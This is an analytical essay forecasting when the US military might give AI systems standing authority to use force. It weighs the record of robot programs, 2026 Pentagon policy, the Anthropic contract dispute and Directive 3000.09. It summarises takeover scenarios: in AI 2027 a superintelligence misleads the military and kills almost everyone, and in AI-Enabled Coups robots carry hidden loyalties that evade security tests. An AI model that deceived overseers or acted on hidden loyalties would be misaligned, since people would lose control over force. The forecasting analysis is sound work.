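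Such lists overrepresent failures, partly because a target that an army meets looks like ordinary procurement and few people remember it as a forecast. Journalists also turn guesses into predictions, which can then fail. European Security & Defence's *Rise of the Robot Warrior* (2021) presents General Carter's guess as a prediction. The headline that gave General Cone's remark a 2030 deadline appears in the references of Rossiter's article, where a reader could easily mistake the remark for a dated forecast.

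Counting only the targets whose dates have passed creates the opposite bias. The Robotic Combat Vehicle was due in fiscal year 2028, so a count made in 2026 would leave it out, even though the Army has already given up on it.

One remedy is to take every dated target from a single document written before anyone knew the results. The National Research Council's 2002 study gave four dates, one of which proved correct, so the rule gives (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 33 percent. The Army's 2017 strategy had five aims for 2020. It met two, partly met a third by ordering load carriers for infantry squads, and missed automated resupply. The remaining aim, to clear routes more effectively, is too vague to score. Counting the load carriers as half a success gives (2.5 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 58 percent.

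The samples are too small for the difference between 33 and 58 percent to show that the Army had become better at setting targets. The pattern within each document is clearer. The targets that the Army met were for small machines that a soldier controls, and the clear misses were for vehicles that had to find their own way or carry supplies without a driver. A new target for pocket-sized drones therefore deserves much better odds than one for self-driving combat vehicles, even if the Army announces both together.

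## What the record implies for forecasts of military authority given to AI

Judging by past targets, a new military robot program has roughly a 14 to 58 percent chance of meeting its date, depending on which cases one includes. Forecasters who worry about AI mostly make a different prediction, that armed forces will give AI systems standing authority, meaning permission to act that lasts for a whole operation or longer, without a person approving each act.

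### The forecasts at issue

The most detailed of these forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company uses its AI systems to build better ones. In August 2027 the US president is still asking whether it is safe to connect such systems to military command networks. By December the company has a superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every mental task. In 2028 the superintelligence convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and "top brass puts aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop". By 2029 both countries have large numbers of new weapons, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

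This is one ending of *AI 2027*, and it follows from a committee's 6–4 vote in 2027 to keep using a model that the company's own safety researchers distrust. In another ending, the company slows down, and a small group of its leaders and government officials ends up in control of the superintelligence. *AI 2027* describes its authors as "not particularly attached" to the scenario and says they explored many others. Its summary of the central capability forecast is also hedged: "By 2027, we may automate AI R&D".

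The scenario gives no probability for the military handover. If generals are still approving strikes at the end of 2028, one branch of the scenario will have failed, but that would be little evidence about the other branches.

Forethought, a British research group, published a related warning, *AI-Enabled Coups*, in the same month. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that coups have always needed many people willing to obey, and that a leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need those people. They also worried that military robots could have hidden loyalties that security tests fail to catch. Their argument is a reason to care about who has authority over these systems, but it cannot be scored as a forecast because they gave no date by which armies would replace their people.

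Official American statements are even vaguer. According to NDTV, the US military wrote in its April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine that the speed of future war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". General Milley gave no date either when he guessed in 2024 that AI could command robots.

### The case for discounting them

In the table of cases, every robot program whose deadline has passed either missed it or delivered less than its backers had promised. Many of those backers had money, a schedule and the support of senior officials. People who now expect armies to hand decisions to machines within four years are predicting a bigger change, and most of them know less than those backers did about how armies buy and test equipment.

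*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more generally that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because organizations have to learn what a system gets wrong before they rely on it. One of its examples is Epic's software for warning hospitals about sepsis, which did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the software's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting doctors' suspicions. Targeting software trained on strikes that analysts had already approved could have the same flaw.

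Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They see many "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic effects, including building products, changing how organizations work and dealing with regulation. Some of their critics accept this part. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields and disputes only the conclusion that AI is therefore an ordinary technology.

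Narayanan and Kapoor's argument leaves a gap here because they treat the military as an exception, with "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis" (quoted in Sullivan 2026). In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that the usual brakes are weak in the military for three reasons. Rivalry rewards armies that adopt early, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the consequences of failure, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding errors.

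Sullivan is probably right about civilians, but an army suffers directly when its weapons harm its own troops. Officers lost confidence in SWORDS without outside scrutiny. If this difference matters, commanders will delegate earliest where no friendly soldiers are nearby, such as at sea, in the air and far behind enemy lines.

### The case that the comparison misleads

Most of the missed goals required an army to buy new vehicles. The Robotic Combat Vehicle went from plan to cancellation in six years. Software for choosing targets can go into drones, missiles and command posts that an army already owns, and the supplier can update it in days. Many of the obstacles that stopped ground robots, such as ditches, tall grass and broken rollers, do not affect software that ranks targets on a screen.

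The goal Congress set in 2000 required only remote control, so its failure is weak evidence about whether commanders will delegate authority to AI. The 2002 timetable and Project Alpha's forecast are more relevant because they concerned machines that act by themselves, and they were also too optimistic.

War also speeds adoption. According to Sullivan, the Ukrainian government's Brave1 agency runs a program, "Test in Ukraine," that lets foreign companies try their weapons at the front. The head of Brave1 promoted it by saying that nobody has to wait months for a testing permit. But the war has so far mostly added machines that people steer, although jamming is pushing both armies to delegate more to the machines.

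Forecasts about AI software have tended to underestimate progress, unlike forecasts about robots. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected a score of about 13 percent, and the best system reached 50 percent. A forecaster who had added ten years to every date because of the record on ground robots would have been even further off.

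This lesson extends less clearly to weapons. A mathematics problem comes complete and in writing, but software looking for a tank under a camouflage net has to work from incomplete sensor data while the crew tries to fool it. Perception problems like this held back ground robots for decades, though software looking down from a drone has an easier view than a scanner 60 cm above the grass. The fast progress of language models is therefore better evidence about planning and analysis than about recognizing targets.

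### Chatbots in weeks, targeting software in years

The Pentagon adopted language models quickly. In mid-2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, Sullivan reports. Together they are worth at most about one-thousandth of a year's defense budget. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a website that gives personnel a government version of Google's Gemini. A month later he added xAI's Grok and promised leading models on every classified and unclassified network, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

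The site is meant for all three million military and civilian personnel. No earlier program in the record reached so many people so soon, but access is an easy standard to meet. An office worker can try a chatbot on the day it appears and ignore its mistakes, but no one can do that with a missile.

Targeting software took much longer than GenAI.mil to reach wide use. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. After employees protested, Google, its best-known contractor, announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main supplier. By 2025 the system had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to about $1.3 billion. Eight years is still quick by the standards of Army ground robots, since General Dynamics worked on the Autonomous Navigation System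 for about as long without finishing it.

Israel's experience in Gaza suggests how much such software can change military practice without any formal delegation of authority. Sullivan reports that two programs, Lavender and Habsora, helped the Israeli military increase the targets it identified from 50 a year to 100 a day, about 730 times the earlier rate. Outsiders cannot tell how accurate the programs were. If an officer spent 20 minutes checking each target, 100 targets would take about 33 hours, or about four officers working ordinary shifts, so the volume alone does not force an army to stop checking. Commanders who want strikes faster than four officers can approve them could add officers, or they could let the checks get shorter until approval means little.

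In its January 2026 strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the administration has renamed the Defense Department, called for an "AI-first" force and set deadlines for creating it. The newest commercial models were to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and seven showcase projects had six months to give their first demonstrations. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

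Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered a funding review for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, and he told the department's AI office to measure success by how fast and how widely people use the systems. A program manager can do well on those measures without any machine gaining authority to fire. The strategy's public text sets no date for giving AI that authority, although there is also a classified annex.

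At least one project seems to have kept to its schedule. On June 25, two weeks before the six months were up, the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, adds that the system would continuously scan intelligence and operational data to offer commanders options. Officials said it would not select or attack targets by itself. This is only an announcement, and Replicator showed that announcements are weaker evidence than working systems.

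Other orders from 2026 follow a similar pattern.

| Order | What it speeds up | Who keeps the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Software rules, in force September 8 | writing code with AI | a person must approve AI changes to safety-critical functions |
| Counter-drone memo, September 28 | legal reviews, within 10 days; approvals of tested systems, within days or weeks | rules on using the weapons unchanged |
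| Classification pilot, October | handling of secret documents | not clear from public accounts |
| Autonomous Warfare Command memo, November 30 | a new headquarters, operating by October 1, 2027 | a four-star officer |

The software rules are the clearest case. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that officials praised AI as a major aid to speed and quality but told developers to treat its code as unverified and held them fully accountable for it. In the counter-drone memo, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons. Permission to use a weapon can come long after its delivery. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he also wrote that delivering a system is no success unless operators have the permissions and training to use it lawfully.

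The classification pilot described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) may come closer to real delegation, since software that decides which documents are secret exercises a kind of authority. An organization can hand over dull administrative decisions like this one without much public notice.

The new Autonomous Warfare Command is a target of the older kind. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress does not act, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", meaning from one official to another. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the last new command was Space Command, in 2019.

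### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth also ordered that, within 180 days, every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its contract to keep limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. On February 27, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a national security risk. Less than a day later, according to Sullivan, the US military reportedly used Claude in opening its operations against Iran.

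During the dispute, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, neither side intended such a use, and they disagreed about whether the supplier or the Pentagon could forbid it.

The episode is evidence of fast adoption, since an army does not use a system on the first day of a war unless it already depends on it. It also suggests that a supplier's refusal is a weak obstacle, because the Pentagon had three other large suppliers under contract. Google gave up Maven in 2018, but Palantir continued the work, and by late 2025 Google's model was the first on GenAI.mil. The dispute is much weaker evidence about whether a commander would let Claude fire a weapon, because nobody publicly asked for that.

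### What the directive requires

The Pentagon limits autonomy in its own weapon systems through Directive 3000.09. The central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it bans no category of weapon. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

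Several kinds of weapon need no such approval, including supervised systems like Phalanx that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and guided munitions that pursue a target a person has chosen. Ukrainian drones whose software flies the last few hundred meters would probably qualify as guided munitions of this kind. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover programs that only recommend targets, because they are not weapon systems.

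The Pentagon publishes no list of the weapons that have passed the senior review. Congress has required the Pentagon to report approvals to congressional committees, but the public cannot tell whether any weapons have passed, or how many. A forecaster might therefore correctly predict an approval without knowing it.

The directive may also be changing. President Trump's June memorandum gave officials 90 days to update it. That period ended in early September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether they finished on time. The January strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. Because the directive is policy rather than law, the board could, on a literal reading, waive its requirements, though nothing public suggests that it has.

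The average delay of past vehicle programs is a poor guide to when officials will change the rules on AI authority. The Army's navigation software limited how fast its vehicles could drive across a field, and no policy change could have fixed that. A new directive, however, could change what commanders may authorize as soon as an official signs it.

A serious mistake by an AI system could build opposition to delegation. The 2026 targeting doctrine includes new material on reducing civilian harm, and its drafters conceded that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". They called for clear ethical guidelines but did not supply them. Supporters of delegation can reply that people make many mistakes too. Sullivan reports that military researchers attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

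### An illustrative estimate

Splitting the forecast into parts makes the arguments easier to compare. Kott and Perconti likewise thought that technology and politics "deserve to be forecasted separately".

Suppose the event is that, by the end of 2030, the US military gives an AI system standing authority to choose and attack people or crewed vehicles. Air and missile defense does not count, since Phalanx would make the forecast true already. Three things have to happen:

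- **Capability:** the software can do the job about as reliably as soldiers do.
- **Fielding:** given that, regular units have weapons that carry the software.
- **Authorization:** given both, commanders and politicians let it act.

The chance of the event is the product of the three probabilities. For example, with invented values of 0.9 for capability, 0.5 for fielding and 0.4 for authorization, the chance is 0.18.

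Treating the five clearest missed targets as three independent cases gave a 20 percent chance that the next target would be met. Using 0.2 as the probability of fielding cuts the result to 0.07. Fielding is much easier for software that runs on weapons already in service, and a probability of 0.9 raises the result to 0.32.

| Route | Capability | Fielding | Result if authorization is 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
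|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| New robots, judged by past programs | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Software on existing weapons | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

The 0.9 for fielding is for at least some regular units having the software. If the forecast required a large share of the force to have it, the number should be much lower, since even in Ukraine only a small minority of FPV drones had guidance software in 2025.

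The forecast comes true if either route succeeds. If both depend on the same capability and authorization, and their chances of being fielded are independent, the chance that at least one is fielded is 1 − (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.92. Including the chances of capability and authorization brings the overall forecast to 0.33. Without the discount for past failures, the robots' chance of being fielded would be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the overall forecast would be 0.34. The history of missed robot targets therefore lowers the forecast by about one percentage point, because an army that wants to delegate does not have to wait for the robots.

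Authorization matters far more, but the record offers little evidence about it. Few machines have reached the point where commanders had a working weapon and had to decide how much to trust it. Commanders accepted Phalanx and the armed Predator. Army leaders kept SWORDS behind sandbags, and Congress banned weapons on ground robots in 1987. Two of the four were acceptances, so the rule of succession gives a 50 percent chance that the next will be accepted, with a 90 percent range of 19 to 81 percent. With no cases, the same rule gives a range of 5 to 95 percent, so the four narrow it only somewhat. Only Phalanx involved delegation, since people fired the other weapons.

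In 2003, Patriot air-defense batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. The Army kept using Patriot. Fahey warned that a single accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. That may be true of a machine few people want, but commanders considered Patriot essential.

Multiplying the average probabilities also gives too low an estimate, because war makes both fielding and authorization more likely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a major war by 2030, and the probabilities of fielding and authorization are 0.9 and 0.8 in war and 0.4 and 0.3 in peace. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, as in the starting estimate, but the correct result is 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3), or about 0.22 instead of 0.18. The forecast is 0.11 if peace holds and 0.65 if war breaks out.

 

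*AI 2027* needs a separate calculation because its handover depends on superintelligence by the end of 2027, and few people would give that a 90 percent chance. Someone who gives it a 10 percent chance cannot consistently give that version of the handover more than 10 percent, however willing the military is to delegate.

### Which kinds of delegation each reading covers

People use "handing decisions to AI" for several different things, and the history of military robots bears on them unequally.

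| Kind of delegation | New machines needed | Value of the robot record | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office decisions, such as classifying documents | none | almost none | pilot program |
| Recommending targets | none | slight | in use, with a person approving |
| Finishing an attack on a target a person chose | guidance kits | some, on production | in use on a minority of drones in Ukraine |
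| Choosing targets with weapons already in service | software, perhaps sensors | slight | possible after senior review; no public list of approvals |
| Choosing targets with new robot vehicles | many | high | prototypes |
| Running campaigns, as in *AI 2027* | none at first | almost none | agents that offer commanders options |

The skeptical reading is strongest for robot vehicles that navigate and find targets on their own, because they have to pass every test that the earlier programs failed and then get permission to fire. The record gives strong reason to doubt forecasts that many armies will have them by 2030. It gives equally strong reason to doubt any forecast that needs robots in large numbers, including the version of Forethought's warning in which machines replace most of an army's soldiers.

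The other reading fits software that runs on equipment an army already has. Missed goals for robotic vehicles are no reason to expect delays with such software, and the speed of GenAI.mil is some reason to expect fast adoption. Target recognition is harder to place, but Maven's eight years suggest that its adoption will be slower than that of chatbots and faster than that of robot tanks.

Neither reading deals well with authority that passes to machines without an order. In *AI 2027*, the superintelligence of mid-2028 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. A commander who approves every item on a program's list keeps formal control, and the directive would not apply to the program. To detect such a shift, an army would have to record how often its officers reject the software's recommendations and how long they take to decide. Armies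 have not published those figures, and Sullivan's account of military secrecy gives little reason to expect them to.
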